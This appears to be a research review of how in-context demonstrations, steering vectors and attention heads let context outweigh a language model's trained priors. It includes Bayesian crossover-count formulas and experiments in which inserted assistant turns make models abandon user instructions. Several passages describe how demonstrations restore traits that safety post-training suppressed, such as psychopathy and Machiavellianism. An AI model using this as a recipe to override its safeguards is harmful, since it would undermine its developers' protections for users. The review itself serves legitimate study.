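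Li and colleagues describe a small theoretical model that suggests how this can happen. It has two layers with one head each, and it can both recall facts and continue a pattern from its context. The second head does both jobs, but it needs the first head's output to continue the pattern. When the model continues the pattern instead of recalling the fact, removing either head seems to help memory. But the second head is what recalls the fact once the first is gone, so removing both eliminates the memorised answer as well as the pattern.

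Some heads did have a consistent effect. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects heads that work in the same direction in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once to record their outputs, then adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run, so that changes to early heads don't distort the signal from later ones. When the conflicting context was a coherent paragraph, JuICE raised Gemma's average accuracy in answering from memory from 0.2% to 73.4% across six sets of facts, even though the researchers had chosen the heads using only capital cities. Jin and colleagues' pruning method reached 42.4%.

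### A single direction for reliance on context

If heads change role, a signal from earlier in the network may determine which answer they deliver. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for this signal in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of prompts with the same false passage and question but opposite instructions, such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". They then searched the vector at the final token, after layer 16, for one direction that encoded which instruction the prompt contained.

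A direction is a fixed vector u of length 1, and the model's position along it is a single number, u·h, where h is the current vector. The researchers replaced that number with a chosen value c and left everything else unchanged:

new h = h − (u·h)u + cu.

The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to favour the context or −6 to favour memory. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. After reading that London is the capital of France, for example, it had to answer London at 6 and Paris at −6. The fine-tuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. Using the same direction, the ordinary chat version without this fine-tuning scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without examples but did well when the prompt included ten. The researchers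 found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

These results are compatible with role switching and may partly explain it. Minder and colleagues could not transfer either answer from one prompt to another without changing layer 24. They hypothesise that this layer brings in either the memorised answer or the passage's answer, depending on a signal from earlier layers. If so, the signal could keep the same meaning while the parts that respond to it change what they contribute. Li and colleagues likewise attribute heads' changing roles to the input they receive from earlier layers.

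But neither study tested both claims on the same prompts. Minder and colleagues did not check whether rewriting a bare sentence as a paragraph moved the model along their direction, as it would have to if the direction explained the reversed heads. They found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions. It can clearly control the answer without an instruction, but that doesn't prove that a model given no instruction normally settles conflicts this way. It also worked better when the passage stated the answer outright than when the model had to infer it.

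### Repeated phrases and varied examples

A model that reads demonstrations can copy words from the earlier replies, or it can infer what those replies have in common and follow that pattern. Research on in-context learning links these two behaviors to different kinds of attention head.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on sequences of the form A B … A. At the second A, the head attends to the B that followed the first A and makes another B more probable. This works even for random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. The paper also argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally.

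A function vector carries a task the model has inferred from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studies tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals. Researchers compute a function vector by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts that demonstrate one task. When they add the vector to the model's activations on a new prompt, the model can perform the task without useful examples. In GPT-J, several of the heads that contributed most attended to the answers in the examples but did not continue random repeated sequences, so they were not ordinary induction heads.

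Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then gave the models ten examples of a task followed by a new case. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they repeated the test without removing those heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it greatly.

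Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from what each study measured. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though their lead shrank as models got larger. The two mechanisms also seem related, since many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

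This suggests that a repeated phrase may influence a model's wording more than varied examples do, but its behaviour less. Suppose five earlier assistant turns all say "No, the rhymes are forced." Induction heads would make those exact words more likely in the next reply, even if the new poem doesn't rhyme. Five different criticisms of five different poems offer less wording to copy, but they could produce a function vector for candid criticism, which would apply to the new poem too. This is an inference from Yin and Steinhardt's results, since they did not compare repeated with varied replies.

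Copying isn't automatic either. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies attention heads in three small models that make a repeated name less likely when a different name is correct. But when a model does repeat an inserted line such as "I hate being helpful", induction heads alone could explain the repetition.

### From facts to dispositions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers, usually the name of a city, a person or a company. These are convenient because researchers can compare the model's scores for two words at one position. But flattery can be spread across a whole reply, and there may be no single word that determines whether the reply praises or criticizes.

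Li and colleagues' proverb tests are a little closer to tests of behaviour. The prompt called for an unfamiliar ending to a proverb, and the model had to produce it despite a strong habit of giving the usual one. JuICE raised Gemma's success rate from 26.5% to 74.6%, and the two Llama models improved by similar amounts. JuICE can therefore weaken a habit of wording as well as the recall of a fact, but the habit is still a memorised string.

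Minder and colleagues cite studies of how models encode refusal, humour and sentiment, which suggest that dispositions can also have their own directions. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering along such a direction as a shift in the prior term. A disposition could therefore plausibly compete with text in the context through similar additions to the model's activations. This evidence doesn't show that the heads and directions that settle conflicts over facts also settle conflicts over behaviour.

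Minder and colleagues leave open whether their direction affects other behaviours, such as following instructions. One could test this by putting the statement "I never flatter" in the context of a model that tends to flatter, setting the direction to favour the context, and asking the model about a weak poem. If the model were less likely to praise the poem than at the same setting without the statement, the direction would affect more than factual answers. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

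## How many examples does it take to outweigh a trained behaviour?

The number of examples needed depends on how unlikely the demonstrated behaviour is before any examples and on how much evidence each example provides. In tests with yes-or-no personality questions, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters switched from their default answers to the demonstrated ones within 128 examples, and a model with 70 billion parameters switched after a few. A formula derived from Bayes' rule predicts these switches closely. It is less clear whether the models work in a Bayesian way, because other curves fit similar data about as well.

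### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the Bayesian rule that Bigelow and colleagues apply to text in the context, in which the log-odds of a concept equal a prior term, b, plus the evidence from the text. Here the concept, c, is that the replies in the context come from a speaker with a certain trait, and the alternative, c′, is that they don't. The remaining steps show how the evidence grows with the number of demonstrations, N.

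The first assumption is that each answer that doesn't fit a concept lowers the probability of the demonstrations under that concept by the same factor. In these experiments all the answers fit c and none fit c′, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N.

The second assumption is that later demonstrations count for less. Earlier studies had found that a model's surprise at the nth example, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that example, falls roughly as A/n^α towards a constant floor. Adding up these terms for N examples gives approximately

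A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A·N^(1−α)/(1−α).

Writing γ for A/(1−α), the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour become

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here γ is the strength of the demonstrations and α is the discount for repetition. Doubling the number of demonstrations doubles the evidence if α is 0, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if α is 0.4.

The last step assumes that the model's probability of giving the matching answer equals the probability it assigns to the concept. The probability of the behaviour is then p = σ(log-odds), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability. One equation in the paper has a minus sign in front of the log-odds, which would make the behaviour less likely with each demonstration. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because it conflicts with the paper's definition and its final formula.

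### The crossover count

The demonstrated behaviour becomes as likely as not when the log-odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover count:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If b is already positive, the behaviour is the default and no examples are necessary.

Suppose γ is 1.5 and α is 0.4. These values and the two priors in the table are invented. Before any demonstrations, the model shows the behaviour in about one in 400 replies if b = −6, and about one in 8,000 if b = −9.

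| Demonstrations | Probability of the behaviour, b = −6 | Probability of the behaviour, b = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 40 | more than 0.99 | 0.99 |

The crossover count is about 10 examples in the first case and about 20 in the second, so a prior 1.5 times as strong needs about twice as many examples. The count grows faster than the prior because of the discount. Without it, the counts would be 4 and 6, in the same ratio as the priors.

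The table also shows why the effect of a few examples can be a poor guide to the effect of many. With five demonstrations, the second model's log-odds of showing the behaviour rise from −9 to about −5, but the behaviour still appears in fewer than one reply in a hundred, so a tester might conclude that the examples had no effect. The log-odds rise throughout, and fastest at the start, although the probability appears to jump suddenly later.

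N* depends on b and γ only through their ratio. Halving the strength of each demonstration therefore has the same effect as doubling the prior, and either change would roughly triple the number of demonstrations needed in this example. A behaviour may be hard to displace because its prior is strong or because the examples against it are weak evidence, and the crossover count alone is not enough to tell which.

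A weak disposition should take only a few examples to outweigh. If a model praises a weak poem nine times out of ten, the log-odds of a candid reply are −2.20, and with the same invented γ and α, about two examples of candid replies would be enough. But nobody appears to have measured γ for flattery, so the real number could be much higher.

### Steering as a change in the prior

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without adding text. In activation steering, they compute a vector d from the model's activations and add a multiple of it, m·d, at one layer as the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues computed d by taking the average activation for answers that matched a trait and subtracting the average for answers that didn't.

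They assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that the log-odds of the concept rise in a straight line as the activations move in that direction. Adding m·d then adds a constant amount, a·m, where a depends on the length of d. The full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Since a·m doesn't depend on the text, it works like a change in b. Suppose a is 3, another invented value, and the prior is −6 as before. Steering towards the trait with m = 1 makes the effective prior −3 and lowers the crossover count from about 10 to about 3. Steering away with m = −1 makes it −9 and raises the count to about 20.

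Calling this a change in the model's prior belief is partly a matter of interpretation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses steering in a simplified mathematical model and finds that it multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, which depends on the steering strength and a fixed score for that token. The log-odds between "Yes" and "No" would therefore shift linearly with steering strength, and explaining this doesn't require beliefs. The Bayesian account adds the prediction that the effects of steering and demonstrations sum, which Bigelow and colleagues could test.

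The prediction holds only for moderate steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering followed the formula up to a strength of about 3 in either direction for three of the traits tested, and about 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the model's answers moved towards an even split between Yes and No, even after many demonstrations. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The researchers suggest that such models may represent beliefs differently, or that their method of computing the vector didn't work on this model.

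### How well the formula predicts behaviour

The main test used five sets of 1,000 questions, with each set about a trait that the models rarely display by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The answer that fitted the trait was Yes for half the statements and No for the rest, so a model couldn't match the trait by always answering Yes.

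Bigelow and colleagues showed the models between 0 and 128 demonstrations, formatted as earlier exchanges between a user and the assistant. For each number of demonstrations, they drew 100 random sequences, followed each with a random question, and averaged the probability of the matching answer. They repeated this at different steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each model and trait. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to these averages. To check the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results for those. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the models' behaviour.

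| Model | Probability of the matching answer | Crossover count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Predicting the crossover count, N*, is a harder test than predicting the probabilities. Many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so any curve that rises in roughly the right place will correlate well with them, but predicting N* requires finding where the rise occurs. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was somewhat lower (0.87) for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

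These correlations are for predictions at new steering strengths, with the same traits and numbers of demonstrations as in the fitted data, so they don't show that someone could predict a model's response to fifty examples from its response to five. The researchers also chose traits they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the results can't rule out dispositions that examples never displace.

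The formula also describes an average over different sequences of examples. If some sequences cross over sooner than others, the average curve will rise more gradually than the curve for any one conversation. A single conversation could therefore switch before or after N*, and more abruptly than the fitted curve suggests.

Llama 3.1 8B needed more demonstrations to adopt narcissism than to adopt the other four traits, and steering towards narcissism also had less effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both the examples and the steering vector carried a weaker signal for this trait. If so, the difference may lie mainly in γ and a, and need not reflect an especially strong prior against narcissism.

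### An earlier Bayesian law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already derived a curve of this kind. They give the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n examples as

p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternative. P⁺ is the probability of a demonstrated answer if the model is following the demonstrated behaviour, and P⁻ is the probability of the same answer if the model is following the alternative. K is the learning efficiency, which lets an example count for more or less than one full update.

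The expression is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻, and the weight moves towards P⁺ as examples accumulate. The log-odds of that weight are

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn·log(P⁺/P⁻).

Like Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this one has a prior term and an evidence term, but it has no discount for repetition, as if α were 0. It also lets the probability level off at P⁺ instead of 1, so a model can fully adopt the demonstrated behaviour and still carry it out imperfectly.

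Without a discount, lowering the prior offers little protection. Suppose P⁺ is 0.9, P⁻ is 0.3 and K is 1 (again invented). If the demonstrated behaviour has a prior of 1%, it becomes as plausible as the alternative after 4.2 examples. If training cuts the prior to 0.1%, the number rises only to 6.3. Each further tenfold cut adds about two examples. With a discount, each cut takes more examples to offset, because later examples count for less.

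Arora and colleagues also tried to predict results for later examples from results for earlier ones, which the test on personality questions did not do. They used small models trained on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and compared its predictions with the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a simple power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. But when they fitted the curves to the first half of the examples, the others usually did as well as the Bayesian law or slightly better.

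The curves fit about equally well on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they don't claim to have proved that the models learn this way. The same caution applies to the later formula, because a good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence about what produced the curve.

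The 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 405B, is the largest in either study. There seems to be no published fit for the largest current models.

### What fine-tuning changes

If the Bayesian description is right, post-training could suppress a behaviour in two ways. It could lower the behaviour's prior, in which case enough examples would bring the behaviour back, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how to carry the behaviour out, so that examples would restore less of it. Arora and colleagues used their law to separate these effects.

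The first experiments used toy models built like GPT-2, with up to 16 layers. The training text came in equal shares from five random processes (hidden Markov models), each with its own statistical patterns. Models with at least three layers could identify the process from examples. The law's fitted priors were roughly equal, so they reflected the actual mix of processes in the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from one process only. The prior shifted abruptly towards that process once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly while leaving the models' knowledge of the other four processes mostly intact, but larger amounts reduced that knowledge too. The claim that fine-tuning only changes the prior is therefore reasonable for these models only when the fine-tuning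 is light.

Preference training with DPO had broader effects. The preferred texts came from one process and the rejected texts from the others. DPO lowered the probability that the models gave to typical text from every process, including the preferred one. This can happen because DPO rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected texts, and the gap can grow even while both become less probable. All the curves, Bayesian or not, fitted worse as DPO continued. After enough DPO, a fixed body of knowledge with an adjustable prior no longer described the models well.

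Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, on tests that included three of the same personality traits. Tuning lowered the prior probability of the undesirable traits, but with enough examples the tuned model's fitted belief in the demonstrated trait still approached certainty. Examples could also restore behaviour that post-training had suppressed for safety. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning lowered the prior of such behaviour but didn't make it harder to learn from examples, perhaps because developers use much less computing power for tuning than for pretraining.

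The fitted parameters make the second half of that conclusion less certain. If the prior alone had changed, K and P⁺ would have stayed about the same, but both changed considerably on the three personality sets.

| Trait | K before tuning | K after tuning | P⁺ before tuning | P⁺ after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
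| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover demonstrations of the trait and demonstrations of its opposite.)

Each example adds K·log(P⁺/P⁻) of evidence. Tuning lowered K, which suggests slower learning, but it also raised P⁺, which has the opposite effect. After many examples, the tuned model gave the demonstrated answer almost every time, while the untuned model levelled off at about 60%. The comparison supports the claims that tuning lowers the prior and that examples can overcome it, but gives weaker support to the claim that tuning leaves the speed of learning unchanged.

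### Examples with changed labels

Personality questions are a limited test because a model may already have learned how a narcissist would answer and only need to identify the character. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a less familiar pattern. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" rotated, so that each label took the meaning of another. The model had to follow the demonstrated meanings instead of the usual ones. The formula still predicted its behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than it had for the personality traits.

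Other evidence on small models is mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models were shown film reviews with positive and negative labels swapped. They gave the swapped label 51.6% of the time on one set of reviews and 52.6% on another. The paper concludes that the models never learned the new labels, citing as evidence that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one. But no answer could match both, because the two labels always differ. Random guessing would also produce the swapped label about half the time, so the examples disrupted the models' default without replacing it.

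By contrast, all the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned labels that had been consistently changed on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Two of the models had only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. One of these, Mamba2, is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention heads. All the models' learning curves had much the same shape, so this kind of relabelling doesn't seem to require a large model or attention heads.

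The consistency of the labels probably matters a great deal. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes earlier work by Min and colleagues in which random labels barely reduced models' accuracy on several classification tasks. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation suggests why. For questions with two possible answers, if k of the N demonstrations contradict the concept, the evidence for it becomes

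γN^(−α)(N − 2k).

When half the demonstrations contradict the concept, the evidence is zero and the model should keep to its default. In the earlier invented example with b = −6, twenty consistent demonstrations raised the probability of the behaviour to 0.95. If five of the twenty showed the opposite behaviour, the evidence would halve and the probability would be about 0.19. Bigelow and colleagues used only consistent demonstrations, so they did not test this prediction. It matters for ordinary conversations, where a model's earlier replies may include both the default behaviour and exceptions to it.

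### When examples oppose what a model expects to see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that read images as well as text. Such a model may say that a peacock in a picture has two legs when the picture clearly shows three. It might be unable to count the legs, or it might be able to count them but still answer from what it knows about birds. The researchers reasoned that examples should help a model that can count the legs but not one that can't.

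The five tasks were counting legs, naming colours, identifying the shapes of traffic signs, and judging the direction and position of objects. Some images were normal. Others, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign, were altered so that the answer training would suggest was wrong. Models received between 0 and 32 examples from the same task, with a balanced mix of normal and altered images where possible, so that a model couldn't do well just by copying the most common label.

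With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and by 2.9 points on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the models were already close to perfect on normal images and had little room to improve.

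The examples also made the models less accurate on normal images. When counting legs, the 235B model gained 29.4 points on altered images but lost 6.3 on normal ones, and the 32B model gained 32.6 and lost 7.0. The examples had weakened the models' reliance on what they had learned about animals, so they sometimes miscounted when recall would have given the right answer.

Further tests suggest that the examples changed which evidence the models used. After 16 examples, their attention shifted from parts of the image that identified the animal towards parts that showed the legs. Without any examples, hiding the parts that supported the expected answer also raised the counting accuracy of another model, Gemma-4 31B, from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding the same number of other parts helped less.

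Examples didn't supply an ability the models lacked. When the models counted between 8 and 16 simple shapes, with no animal to mislead them, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. In the terms of Arora and colleagues' law, examples can raise the weight on a behaviour, but accuracy can't rise above P⁺, the level at which the model can perform it.

Wang and colleagues didn't fit a log-odds curve, so their results can't confirm the formula or provide a crossover count. Their examples also had a different role from those in the personality tests, where nothing except the examples favoured the new answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the picture contained the right answer, and the examples only had to make the model rely on it.

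### Whether larger models need more examples

Larger models might need more examples, since they have learned more from training and could have stronger priors. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* reports that examples improved proprietary models less than open ones, and attributes this to stronger priors in the proprietary models. But the tasks were ordinary ones, in which the examples and the training favour the same answers. A model that already does well on such tasks has little to gain from examples, regardless of how its prior would affect its answers in a conflict.

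Where examples opposed training, the larger models usually changed their behaviour more, or after fewer examples. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personality traits after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. In Wang and colleagues' study, the 4B and 8B models gained much less than the 32B and 235B versions, and the 8B model became 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in altered images. Shuffling the labels in the examples made little difference to the small models, which suggests they barely used the examples' content.

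The formula can account for this. A larger model may have a more negative b, but also a larger γ because it extracts more from each example. The crossover count falls if γ grows faster. This is only a possible explanation, because neither study compares fitted values of b and γ across model sizes.

### What a description is worth in examples

The same reasoning can quantify the effect of text that describes a behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure a description by its effective sample size, the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce a predictor's error by as much as the description does. They treat a description as information about the prior, as Bigelow and colleagues treat steering.

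For a simple statistical task, the number of demonstrations a description is worth can be calculated exactly. The predictor has to find five hidden weights to predict a number from five inputs, and the description gives an approximate value for each weight. If the description is certain to be about the right task and gives each weight to within about 0.1, it is worth 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that it is about some other task, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations before the predictor has seen any.

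The drop is so large because a predictor that has no way to determine whether the description applies must hedge. Hedging leaves at least 19% of the original error (1 − 0.9²), however precise the description is. With five weights to find, each of the first few demonstrations removes about a fifth of the original error, so four or five demonstrations reduce it as much as the description does. Demonstrations can also restore the description's value by showing whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

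Nguyen, Jiang and Kong then trained small networks on this task. Without demonstrations, the networks weighted a description according to how often descriptions had been right in training. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even when every description in the test was correct, and got only 60% of the value an ideal predictor would have.

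The researchers also tested pretrained language models, stating in the prompt how precise and reliable the description was. When the models answered without reasoning first, all of them used a very precise description far less than an ideal predictor would. When they reasoned first, most came close to the ideal.

An instruction such as "Do not flatter me" and a self-statement such as "I never flatter" are descriptions in this sense, though nobody can assign them a precision as in the regression task. If language models treat them similarly, making such a sentence more specific will have little effect when the model has reason to doubt that it applies, and adding a few earlier replies consistent with it could have a much larger effect.

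## What happens when an instruction opposes the pattern of earlier replies?

A few earlier replies that break an instruction are often enough to make a model break it too, especially if those replies all consist of the same few words. Models follow the instruction for longer if the earlier replies are varied, and some also do if the instruction agrees with their training or if they reason before answering. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Camassa and Shiller published in May 2026. Some of the models they tested stopped following the instruction after one contrary reply, while one still followed it after fifty.

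### The experiment

Each conversation begins with an instruction from the user, continues with N inserted assistant turns that disobey it, and ends with a question that the model answers itself. The researchers check whether the answer follows the instruction or continues the pattern of the inserted turns.

With N = 3, a conversation built from their template and sample questions would go as follows. The user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", then asks for the capital of France, the number of planets in the solar system, and the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. After each question, the inserted reply is "EU". The user then asks for the chemical symbol for gold, and the model writes the reply. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

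Four other conditions also use fixed outputs. In one, the instruction calls for "I love being helpful" and the inserted replies read "I hate being helpful"; another swaps the two sentences. The remaining two do the same with "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Eight further conditions call for full-length replies. The instruction tells the model to translate the question into Russian or French, write casually or academically, answer programming questions in JavaScript or Python, or express a like or dislike of being helpful in its answer, while the inserted replies do the opposite.

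Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models with N set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50. They ran 35 sets of questions at temperature zero for every combination of model, condition and N, for a total of about 71,000 replies. Fixed outputs had to match exactly. Programs identified the language or the code in full-length replies, and other language models judged the style and the stated preferences.

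### How soon models give up the instruction

The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all twelve values of N, and the smallest tested N at which the rate was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed outputs: average | Fixed outputs: 50% or lower at | Full-length replies: average | Full-length replies: 50% or lower at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
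| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
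| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | | 43% | |

With fixed outputs, four models followed the instruction 50% of the time or less after a single contrary reply, while Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after fifty. (The paper's text reports six models above 50% at N = 3, but its table supports only four.) GPT-5.2 differed most between the two kinds of output. It stopped following the instruction at once with fixed outputs, but kept following it for more than thirty full-length replies.

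The averages depend on which values of N the researchers chose. Half of the twelve values are 8 or lower, so a model that obeyed up to N = 8 and at no higher value would average 50%, even though it would fail at most lengths between 1 and 50. The 50% points are easier to interpret.

Inserting more turns also moves the instruction further from the final question. A model might stop following the instruction even if the turns in between were harmless, and the experiment has no control with harmless turns. Distance can hardly explain a failure after one to three short replies, but it could contribute to a late failure, such as Llama 3.1 70B's at N = 50.

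General ability explains little of the spread among models with fixed outputs. The rates did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or IFBench, a test of instruction-following. With full-length replies, both correlations were positive (0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench) but not statistically significant with only 13 models.

The two Llama models were the only ones that did worse with full-length replies than with fixed outputs. Camassa and Shiller leave the cause open, but suggest that Meta may have trained the models heavily to obey system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. However, the system prompt here only described the model as a helpful assistant, and the instruction was in the user's first message.

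### When training favours one of the two sentences

The effect of training is clearest in the paired sentences. On average, models followed instructions to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. The rates were 33% for saying the earth is round and 23% for saying it is flat.

Both versions of a pair put the same two sentences in the context and only swap their roles. If a model treated all sentences alike, the swap would make no difference. The gap must therefore come from the weights, which make one sentence more probable than the other whichever role it has. On the log-odds scale, this can be written as

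log-odds of following the instruction = I − E(N) ± d,

where I is the effect of the instruction, E(N) is the effect of N contrary replies, and d is the trained preference for one sentence over the other. The sign is positive when the instruction asks for the sentence that training favours and negative when the inserted replies contain it. Camassa and Shiller did not fit this formula, which only extends the additive account of demonstrations to a case with an instruction.

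Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, at 81 points. Across the two pairs, it followed the instruction 87% of the time when training favoured the instruction and 6% when training favoured the inserted replies. Its overall average implies a rate of about 60% in the neutral condition, so most of the gap comes from how rarely it followed instructions to say that it hated being helpful or that the earth was flat. In those conversations, training and the inserted replies both opposed the instruction, so the low rate doesn't measure the effect of the replies alone.

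The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but several models had almost none. Opus 4.6 alone accounts for about half of the average gap of 12 points. A model with no gap may still have a preference. Qwen3 235B hardly ever followed a fixed-output instruction and Llama 3.3 70B nearly always did, so neither could show much of a gap.

Results for full-length replies were much less consistent. GPT-5.2 was 48 points more likely to follow an instruction to express a liking for being helpful than an instruction to express a dislike, and Sonnet 4.6 was 36 points more likely. For Opus 4.6 the difference shrank to one point. Kimi K2 was 51 points more likely to follow the instruction to express dislike, and the two Llamas were 18 and 12 points more likely. Camassa and Shiller don't explain these reversals. An instruction to express dislike may be more distinctive and so harder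 to overlook among the other replies, or dislike may have been easier for the judging model to recognise. There is strong evidence that a trained preference makes Opus 4.6 more likely to follow a matching instruction when the replies are fixed sentences, but this does not extend to every model or every kind of reply.

### Why varied replies have less effect

Full-length replies differ from fixed outputs in at least two ways. The model has to use the question to write them, and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these properties with two further tests on three models.

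In the classification test, the instruction was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which required reading the question, but every inserted reply was "economics". In the random-facts test, the instruction was to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about an animal, but the inserted replies were varied passages about geography. A second version swapped the topics. The table shows the average rate of following the instruction.

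| Condition | Uses the question? | Varied replies? | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | Yes | No | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, told to write about animals | No | Yes | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Random facts, told to write about geography | No | Yes | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Original full-length tasks | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

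Having to use the question helped Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2 only a little, while varied replies raised the rate for both at least as much as the original full-length tasks had. Llama 3.3 70B, the most resistant model, did worse with varied replies, so the explanation doesn't apply to it.

The random-facts replies were also longer than "EU" or "economics", so the tests don't separate the effect of variety from that of length. Repeating the same paragraph in every inserted turn would help separate them. The tests also don't show whether variety matters in the inserted replies or in the reply that the instruction asks for, since both varied together.

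Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads can easily copy a repeated short output, while varied text gives them less to match, but they did not look inside the models to check. Some support comes from agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as a search engine. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that adding a failed call and its error message to the context made the models more likely to repeat the call. Its probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

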